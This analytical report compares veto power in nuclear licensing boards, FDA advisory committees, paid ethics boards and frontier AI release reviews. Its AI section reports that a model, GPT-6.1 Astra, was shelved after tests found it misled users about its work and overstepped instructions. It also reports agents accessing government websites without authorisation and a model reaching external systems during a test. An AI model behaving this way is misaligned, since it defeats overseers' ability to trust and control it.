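The Long Island Lighting Company received every licence it needed for its Shoreham plant but never sold electricity from it commercially. Construction began in 1973. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate the area after an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning, and New York's governor sided with the county. The company then wrote a plan that relied on its own employees for work such as directing traffic.

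In 1985 a licensing board ruled that the company lacked the legal authority to carry out much of this plan. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that boards would assume local officials would do their best to help in a real emergency. In 1988 a board dismissed the county and other opponents from the case for failing to produce documents, and authorised full-power operation. The NRC issued the licence in April 1989, but two months earlier the company had agreed to close the plant and let the state take it over for one dollar.

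Shoreham is an approval in a count of licences, but the outcome depended on the county and the state, neither of which had formal authority to refuse a reactor licence. The boards showed some independence, because the 1985 ruling supported the county on a central issue. The NRC could respond to such a ruling by changing the rule the board had to apply, but it had to do so publicly.

### Who caused the delay

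A board delays a plant only if the plant is ready to operate before the board decides. If a company finishes construction in June and the board decides in April, the hearing causes no delay, even if it lasted three years. If the board decides in September, the delay is three months.

At Byron, the refusal can explain at most nine months of the more than nine years between the construction permit and the full-power licence. The NRC issued the low-power licence only 15 days after the board's approval, so the plant was probably ready by then, but this doesn't show that it had been ready since January. At Shoreham, an emergency diesel generator broke down in a test in 1983, so the company had equipment to fix while the dispute over evacuation continued. Later, the dispute clearly held up a finished plant.

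The delay at Vogtle came mainly from construction problems and the bankruptcy of the contractor, Westinghouse, not from licensing boards. The NRC granted the combined licence in February 2012, about four years after the application. The owners had hoped to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but the first began commercial operation in 2023 and the second in 2024.

The direct costs of hearings are also small next to the cost of a reactor. Gayed reports an NRC estimate that applicants, opponents and the agency together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or about $4 million for each of the 15 proceedings. The new Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion. But direct costs don't include the cost of delay. A company that has borrowed billions pays interest every month, so holding up a finished plant can cost far more than the hearing itself.

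### Whether hearings are a formality

Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper studied several licensing disputes for their 1974 book *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*. They concluded that the hearings were largely a charade because the outcome was already settled. By the time a board met, the company and the regulator's staff had usually negotiated for many months and agreed that the plant should go ahead. The opponents had to argue against both, with little money for experts.

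The same year, an AEC appeal board gave a more favourable account in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana. It said that opponents had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. Both accounts can be true, since a hearing can improve a plant even if it almost never stops one. But the appeal board was defending a system it belonged to, and knowing which issues opponents raised doesn't show how many led to changes.

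The case against the mandatory hearing is stronger, and the NRC now largely accepts it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the hearing had "declined in importance". In June 2026 the commissioners decided that another formal check on the staff's review was unnecessary. The mandatory hearing is now a public meeting that the staff run soon after accepting an application. Local people can speak at it, which they could not do before, but it no longer gives anyone outside the staff a chance to find the staff's finished review inadequate.

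The NRC justified the change partly by pointing out that Congress had split up the AEC in 1974, so that the agency regulating nuclear power no longer promoted it. It also cited the staff's experience and the documents now available online. But a presidential order of May 2025 directs the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This weakens the argument that the original reason for an independent check has disappeared, though considering those benefits isn't the same as promoting the industry, which was part of the AEC's job.

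### Faster hearings in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) acknowledged that the existing hearing schedules would usually exceed these deadlines "by a significant margin". The agency interprets the deadlines as applying to approval only if an application meets the requirements, so in its view they do not oblige it to approve an unsafe reactor.

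The final hearing rule took effect on 3 December 2026 for newly announced proceedings. It has three tracks, with targets for completion of 262 days after the hearing notice for the most complex cases, 217 days for most renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 days for the simplest. Opponents still have 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases, but only 45 or 30 in the others. Boards can extend their own decision deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

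The NRC softened some of its earlier proposals. Gayed notes that it dropped a plan to make opponents present more of their evidence at the start, and kept the right of groups to appear without a lawyer. The tests for standing and for admitting contentions stay the same. The agency also kept licensing boards as the usual judges of contested cases, citing their independence and expertise. The boards' formal power to refuse has therefore not changed, but opponents in simpler cases have much less time to find an expert and write an admissible contention.

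Other changes affect reviews outside the boards. In October the NRC made it easier for companies to rely on earlier authorisations of a reactor design by the Energy or War Department, according to an NRC notice. In November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports the agency's argument that this focuses the experts' time where it is most useful. That may be true, but the committee will have fewer chances to notice a problem in a design that the staff consider routine.

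Recent approvals are little evidence of how much authority the boards have. In March 2025 a licensing board rejected every contention against restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, and the NRC approved the restart that July. In December 2025 the staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months and found no safety reason to withhold a construction permit. Quick reviews could result from better preparation by companies, more efficient staff or less scrutiny. Research on deadlines in drug review gives some indication of how time pressure can affect reviews, but the nuclear record under the new rules is too short to test whether the same effects occur there.

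A case like Byron would be hard to handle under the new timetable. Hearings will normally no longer wait for the staff's review, and in the most complex cases the board will have 135 days to reach an initial decision. If the company's crucial evidence isn't ready by then, the board can refuse the license because the company hasn't met its burden of proof, or it can wait if it finds an extraordinary reason to do so. Boards that apply the burden of proof strictly could therefore issue more formal refusals under shorter deadlines. A board under pressure to keep to the schedule might instead accept a preliminary report of the kind that Byron's board rejected in January 1984.

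## Whether pay, ties and deadlines change what reviewers approve

It will take years to find out how the NRC's new deadlines affect its boards. But drug reviewers have worked under deadlines for decades, some committee members have had financial ties to the companies they judge, and some ethics boards depend on applicants' fees for income. Researchers can compare decisions made with and without such an incentive, on applications that are as similar as possible. Such comparisons avoid much of the trouble with veto rates. For example, if two committee members vote on the same drug and only one has worked for its maker, the company's choice of what to submit can't explain a difference between their votes.

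### What would prove capture

A difference between votes is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that critics diagnose capture too readily, often from a suggestive story. An early example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railroads to come to share their views as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly quoted this one interested observer's prediction as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, though it does not show what the commission did.

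New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a book's definition of capture, which requires that regulation repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A critic therefore has to show that regulation departed from the public interest, how the industry caused this, and that the industry intended it. Under this definition, a board whose members only share an industry's outlook isn't captured, even if the industry benefits.

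The public interest is probably the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it could be derived from the statutes Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. He also treats capture as ranging from weak to strong.

Suppose the headset's manufacturer hires three members of the hospital's board as consultants, and the board starts approving more of the manufacturer's trials. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence that the extra trials broke the legal criteria, for example by exposing patients to avoidable risks. The critic would also have to show that the consultants caused the extra approvals and that the company hired them to do so. Comparing the consultants' votes with other members' votes can help show that the consultants caused the approvals, but it reveals little about the patients' risks or the company's motives.

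### Financial ties and votes

FDA committees suit this kind of comparison because members declare their financial interests and then cast recorded votes. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) matched interests to votes for 1,379 members of drug committees, covering 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

Members whose only ties were to the company under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. The odds were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, with odds 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

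Odds are the probability of a yes vote divided by the probability of a no vote. If a member without ties votes yes 60 percent of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.49 raises that to 69 percent, and multiplying them by 4.97 raises it to 88 percent. The 4.97 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, calculated from its p-value.

Even a strong bias in one member seldom changes a committee's recommendation. Suppose eleven members vote independently, each with a 60 percent chance of voting yes. One member's vote decides the result only when the other ten split five to five, which happens 20 percent of the time. A tie to the company that makes one member 9 points more likely to vote yes would then make a favourable result about 2 points more likely. For a member of the company's advisory board, the chance of a favourable result rises by about 6 points.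 This may be why a paper described in Gaffney's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (2015) found that conflicts of interest had little practical effect on vote outcomes.

The payments may not cause the higher odds. A company is likely to hire doctors who already think well of its drug or the theory behind it, and they might have voted yes without a fee. Large companies also have more paid advisers. If they submit better applications too, ties would be correlated with favourable votes even if the payments had no influence, unless the statistical adjustments removed that correlation. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) also points out that reviewers with ties may have more expertise.

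Pham-Kanter's results can be used to partly test whether expertise explains the favourable votes. Leading experts probably advise several companies, so if expertise were the explanation, members with ties to both the company and its competitors should also have been clearly more favourable, and they weren't. However, a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance, so this is only weak evidence against the expertise explanation.

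Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) had mixed results, which depended partly on which ties it counted. Using the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, it found a consistent but weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval. With a broader measure, the relation was significantly negative, and members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did.

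The official declarations may also miss some ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has focused less on representatives whose advocacy groups receive drug company money. Members of the public who speak at meetings may have ties as well. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82 percent of speakers backed approval, and that those who disclosed a conflict were 11 percent more likely to do so. Support was 99 percent among patients and relatives with experience of the drug. People whom a drug has helped have good reason to travel to a meeting, so their support could be nearly unanimous even if no one were paid.

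Pham-Kanter's study supports a plausible mechanism by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but only for advisers with a single client. None of these studies shows that companies paid people in order to win votes, and a favourable vote is consistent with the public interest if the drug deserved approval. A better test would compare the later safety records of drugs that passed only because of members with ties with those of drugs that would have passed anyway, but votes that close are probably too rare.

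### Voting one at a time or all at once

Members can also influence one another. FDA committee members used to announce and explain their votes in turn, so the last to speak knew how most colleagues had voted. On 1 August 2007, the committees switched to voting simultaneously by pressing buttons and explaining their votes afterwards. The FDA wanted to prevent herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones.

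*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the switch to estimate how much members had herded. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. The second figure is lower because a member who is willing to follow others has to go against her own view only when their votes conflict with it.

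*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. About 45 percent of votes were unanimous before the switch and 26 percent afterwards. Adjusting for differences between the meetings made the fall smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

The paper attributes just over half of the fall to better discussion. Members who vote blind can't wait to see how others vote, so they have a reason to ask questions first. After the switch, members put more of their questions to named colleagues and shared the speaking time more evenly, and the transcripts covered a wider range of topics. The range was also wider on committees whose members had larger financial conflicts, so a committee that excluded every expert with a financial tie could lose some knowledge.

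An older study of one panel on heart devices also fits poorly with simple herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers votes from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Herding should have put them in the majority more often. But the sample excluded unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete.

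The committees recommended approving 67 percent of new drugs before the switch and 72 percent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher who tracked only approvals would have missed a large change in how members reached their decisions. The result is also a reason to be wary of unanimous decisions at ethics boards such as Coast, where members may have agreed with whoever spoke first.

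Recommendations may have become more accurate. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of 70 from before the switch and 5 of 145 from after it. That difference could be chance, and the older drugs had been on sale for longer. There was a clearer fall in new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Of the drugs that had none at approval, 14 of 43 later received one before the switch and 6 of 68 after it. But the same figures imply that the share of drugs with a boxed warning from the start rose from 39 to 53 percent. Some warnings may therefore have come earlier, perhaps because committees noticed more risks or the FDA changed its labelling habits.

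All the committees switched on the same day, so there was no control group. The FDA was also limiting waivers for conflicts of interest over these years. The analysis adjusted for the value of members' conflicts but couldn't adjust for everything else that changed after 2007. Even without these problems, the switch wouldn't be a test of capture, because it bears on how independently members judged and companies had no part in the mechanism.

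### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had to decide on nine in ten applications for priority drugs (those offering a significant improvement over existing treatments) within six months, and nine in ten of the rest within 12 months, later cut to ten. If it missed these targets, it risked losing the fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

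The deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

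It is less clear whether drugs approved near a deadline were more dangerous. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of these drugs later had a serious safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or withdrawal, compared with 3 percent of others. The FDA couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted in July to missing four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. In the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

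Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Small disagreements about dates therefore matter a great deal. If four of the 13 had been approved at other times, the comparison would be 9 of 84 with 15 of 230, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sides probably also disagreed about what counted as near a deadline. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported an FDA official's objection that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before their deadlines, but only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected study counted as such.

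Later work didn't settle the argument. The 2012 paper defined the rush as the last two months before the deadline and again found more problems. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the paper had data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. Another analysis by FDA officials, described by RAPS, found that an approval's closeness to the deadline didn't predict safety problems. But Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that Downing and others did find a link, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

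| Analysis | Drugs | Finding for approvals near the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 314 | 15% had a serious problem, against 5% of others |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal |
| Schick and colleagues | Cleaned version of the 2012 data | No robust or significant link |
| FDA officials | Over 200 | No link with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
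| Downing and others | 222 | More safety events, including FDA safety notices |

The difficulty of some reviews, the most obvious rival explanation, probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so those still undecided near the deadline could be riskier to begin with. But the 2012 paper's comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have raised the comparison group's rate of problems and narrowed the gap.

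These studies have a more serious limitation as evidence about veto rates, because they cover only approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues left out refused drugs partly because the FDA's data on them were incomplete. They also noted that refusing a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, with little risk to the agency's reputation. A hurried agency could therefore refuse more good drugs and approve more bad ones. In the submission model, larger errors raised the veto rate even though the standard stayed the same, and a deadline could have the same effect.

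*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looked for rushed approvals where no law set a deadline. December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of those in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8 percent under an even spread. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

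Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of harm, including deaths. The difference remained after adjusting for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, and the drugs approved in December didn't appear more novel or complex. Companies didn't seem to time their applications to get a lax December review, since American applications didn't surge in the months that would have led to one. Reports of harm are an imperfect measure, because popular drugs attract more of them. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't count the patients who benefited from earlier approval.

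The deadline studies are moderate evidence that time pressure can weaken scrutiny, and much weaker evidence of capture. Drug companies wanted faster reviews, and by 2008 their fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on reviewing new drugs. But patient groups also wanted faster reviews, and Congress required them by law. If statutes define the public interest, meeting the deadline serves it, and only approvals that fail the law's tests for safety and effectiveness go against it. The surges before holidays could occur without industry influence if officials wanted to finish pending work.

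### Ethics boards that applicants pay

Independent ethics boards depend on applicants more directly, since a board that refuses a client's study may lose that client's later studies. These boards' share of drug studies nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021, while the number of boards fell. GAO attributes the fall largely to mergers, some of which involved private equity investors. The companies WCG and Advarra grew out of these mergers.

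Federal policy may have helped independent boards grow. Since 2020, HHS-supported studies at more than one institution have generally had to use one board for all their sites. Researchers expected this to bring independent boards more work, because those boards have more experience serving as the single board. Their growth is therefore poor evidence that they are lenient. A company running a trial at 80 hospitals could prefer one quick, experienced board even if it were as strict as any university's.

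Private equity ownership could make a review board more lenient or stricter. An owner who plans to sell in a few years may press for more clients and faster reviews, but a large company also has more to lose from a scandal. University boards also face pressure to approve, since the university wants the grant and the members may know the researcher. Comparing the two kinds of board would measure the difference between these pressures, and equal approval rates could mean that both were too lenient.

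The fairest comparison would send the same applications to university and independent boards. GAO's test with the surgical gel used only independent boards, so it can't show whether a university board would have done better. A larger test would run short of independent boards. If university boards catch a planted flaw 80 percent of the time and independent ones 65 percent, testers would need about 135 reviews from each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only about 46 of the boards GAO counted were independent, so each would have to review about three planted proposals. Boards with the same owner might also share staff and habits, which would make their results less informative.

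Federal agencies inspect few review boards each year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office that oversees research on people aimed for three or four routine ones. About 1,800 organisations run the country's boards, so inspecting each organisation once would take about 13 years at that pace. The agencies consider how much research an organisation reviews when choosing whom to inspect, so large commercial boards may get more visits. But GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. Without such an assessment, it is hard to show whether any board's decisions depart from the public interest.

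Applicants who switch boards after a bad review could provide a natural experiment, because two reviewers with different incentives would judge the same study. If the FDA had adopted the disclosure rule it floated in 2002 and dropped in 2006, and had let researchers see the disclosures, they could have checked whether studies refused by university boards tended to win approval unchanged from commercial ones. That would be good evidence that fees affect decisions, and a company's deliberate search for an easier board would also help show intent. If studies moved in both directions about equally, ordinary disagreement between boards would be a more likely explanation. If applicants usually fixed the problem before trying again, the first board's refusal would have had its intended effect.

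## Frontier AI release decisions: what companies have disclosed

The people who review new models at frontier AI companies usually work for the company that wants to release them, unlike the members of an independent ethics board. The company also chooses what to tell the public about the review, so outsiders have no register of decisions to count and must rely on policy documents, news reports and company announcements.

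### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each launch that the framework covers. The group assesses how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and whether the safeguards are strong enough. It then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee. Leadership decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk.

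OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend tighter conditions or better safeguards. Its listed options do not include recommending that OpenAI abandon the model. A finding of inadequate safeguards amounts to a refusal of the launch as proposed, but OpenAI could just as reasonably record it as a request for changes. The group also tries to make its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Even a strict group might therefore have few recorded refusals.

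OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release. It has the strongest formal authority of any review body at OpenAI, but in November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

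The table compares OpenAI's rules with four other documents from 2025: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed.

| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
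| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Teams that report on the model's abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, which learns of the decision before release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Teams that assess the model and plan a response | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Senior management, by default |
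| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Chief executive and board, by default |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |

Google DeepMind's councils have more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group because they approve the plan themselves. But Google chooses their members and can change the rule that gives them this authority. OpenAI's group is much like an FDA drug advisory committee, except that OpenAI, unlike the FDA, earns money from the products it approves.

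### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of a security incident in which an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution, citing early tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework.

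On 1 September OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to revise the document before any model became this capable, and it was preparing a revision in August. It launched the model in September with stronger safeguards than earlier models had needed.

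GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it wrote better than earlier models and could finish harder tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of the internal safety tests. It was more deceptive, and sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done. It also overstepped its instructions, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

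On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its latest model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

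*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, described the stronger containment the company was using as it resumed that training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next models, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended for customers' "hardest projects", and a cheaper model, Sol. On 18 November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

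### Who stopped it

Beaumont's report does not identify the body that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain spoke for the company as a whole. But under the April 2025 framework, leadership makes every final release decision, so management stopped the model unless the board reversed a decision to launch.

It is hard to tell whether a review body persuaded management not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the launch. Deception isn't one of the three dangers tracked under the framework, but honesty and obedience can count as safeguards when a model is capable enough to do severe harm by itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra, its test results would have given the group grounds to find the safeguards inadequate.

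A model that fails an earlier test might never come up for a launch review. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described a mandatory alignment test that the company introduced with Astra. The test covers how well a model does what people intend, and a model has to pass it before OpenAI uses the model more widely inside the company.

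Or the executives in charge of the product may have seen the scores and dropped the launch themselves. The reviewers would have supplied information without using authority. All three accounts fit Zeff's report that researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

### Refusal, withdrawal or delay

News reports described the decision differently. Beaumont called it a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. Gangwar (2026) called the decision a cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* but thought the model might still come out later.

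"Delay" seems the least accurate word for what happened to this model. Zeff reported that OpenAI would turn to making future models safer, which suggests that it was not just waiting for more tests. It was a refusal if a reviewer or the chief executive turned down a team that wanted to launch, and a withdrawal if the team gave up first. That distinction may not be real where the same managers run both the product and the review.

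For customers, the effect was closer to a delay. They had expected a better Astra in October and got one in mid-November, about two and a half to seven weeks late. The refusal at Byron also turned out to be a delay, but in that case the public could read what the company had done in the meantime to answer the board's objections. Judging the OpenAI case the same way would require the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two sets of tests, and an explanation of whether GPT-6.2 was a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model.

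### How much the case proves

The case is stronger evidence of real authority the more OpenAI wanted to launch. The company had planned an October release, and its annual developer conference, an obvious place to announce a new model, began the day after the news broke.

But OpenAI also had unusually good reasons to hold back. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so the company still had a recent flagship to sell without the upgrade. Launching a more deceptive model that week would also have been embarrassing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, under pressure to take more responsibility for the misuse of their models.

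The faults were also bad for business. A company that pays for an AI agent to update its accounts doesn't want the agent to report updates it never made, or to log in to other systems without permission. The developer's management might have withheld such a model even if the developer had no safety reviewers.

Suppose a company whose reviewers have real authority would shelve a model with these faults 60 percent of the time, and a company that considers only sales would do so 30 percent of the time. Shelving is then twice as likely at the first company, so seeing it would raise an observer's confidence that the reviewers have real authority from 50 to 67 percent. If the fault were instead an ability to design biological weapons, which most customers would never notice, the second company might shelve the model only 5 percent of the time. If the first company's rate stayed at 60 percent, shelving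 would be 12 times as likely there, and the observer's confidence would rise to 92 percent. These percentages are guesses, but they show why shelving a model because it endangers outsiders would be much better evidence of real authority than shelving it for a fault that also annoys customers.

The case is better evidence that OpenAI's tests can change a decision. Testers found that deception had got worse and reported it to people who then called off a launch. A company that ran the tests only for show would probably have released the model.

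### Other delays, limits and withdrawals

AI companies have been holding back models since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Critics at the time accused the company of seeking publicity. The delay cost OpenAI little money, since it had no commercial product.

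Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to approve major releases. In late 2022, it tested a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior approval. Roose (2024) reported the test in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, based on a former OpenAI employee's account. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the test afterwards. This case would count as an approval in a tally of the board's decisions, but it is good evidence that the board lacked real authority over that test, because Microsoft began without it and the board then accepted what had happened.

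In 2026 the US government also became a reviewer. A June executive order created a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to leading models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

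Both cases are evidence of the government's authority, but not evidence about the companies' own reviewers. The Anthropic case also wouldn't appear in a count of decisions on new models, because it was the suspension of an approved product, like an ethics board stopping a study already under way.

Other limits came from the companies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This was a substantial reduction in scope if Anthropic's product team had wanted to sell Mythos to everyone, but the reviewers may have changed nothing if the team had proposed the two versions itself.

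Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first in October 2026. A company might restrict access to a model because it has safety concerns, has too few chips to serve everyone, or wants a few customers to find the bugs first, and the restriction alone doesn't show which reason applies.

| Date | What happened | Who acted | Stated reason | Commercial cost | What followed |
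|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Full GPT-2 held back (deferral) | OpenAI | Fake news and other misuse | Small | Full release in November 2019 |
| Late 2022 | Early GPT-4 tested in India (review bypassed) | Microsoft | None | None | Safety board approved the test afterwards |
| 12 June 2026 | Two Anthropic models taken off the market (suspension) | Commerce Department | Export controls | 19 days without its top two models | Restored on 1 July |
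| 2026 | GPT-5.6 limited at first (descoping) | OpenAI | Government request | Fewer early customers | Wider release |
| August and September 2026 | Frontier training paused (deferral) | OpenAI | Safeguards not ready | Later models | Training resumed with stronger containment |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (refusal or withdrawal) | OpenAI management | Deception and overstepping instructions | October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
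| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon open to selected users (possible descoping) | Google | Unclear | Fewer early customers | Gemini 4 Neon, another model, on 18 November |
| 9 November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 restricted, Fable 5.2 open to all (descoping) | Anthropic | Cybersecurity and biology risks | Fewer buyers for Mythos | Both versions on offer |

The Indian test is the only case in the table where the public knows what a named review body did, and that body approved the test afterward. In most of the other cases, a company or a government acted, and the role of any internal reviewer is unknown. The table includes only cases that became public, so its length depends on what companies announced and what journalists found out.

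### Why nobody can calculate a veto rate

AI companies publish neither their refusals nor the number of applications they decide, and it isn't even clear what an application is.

Gangwar lists OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. Including GPT-6.1 Astra, which was refused, OpenAI made six decisions, for a refusal rate of 17 percent. Even if the six were a fair sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 64 percent. Other reasonable ways of counting give very different rates.

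| What counts as an application | Decided | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each named model | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Each version number (6, 6.1 and 6.2) | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Each named model, with GPT-6.2 Astra as a revised GPT-6.1 Astra | 5 | 0 | 0% |
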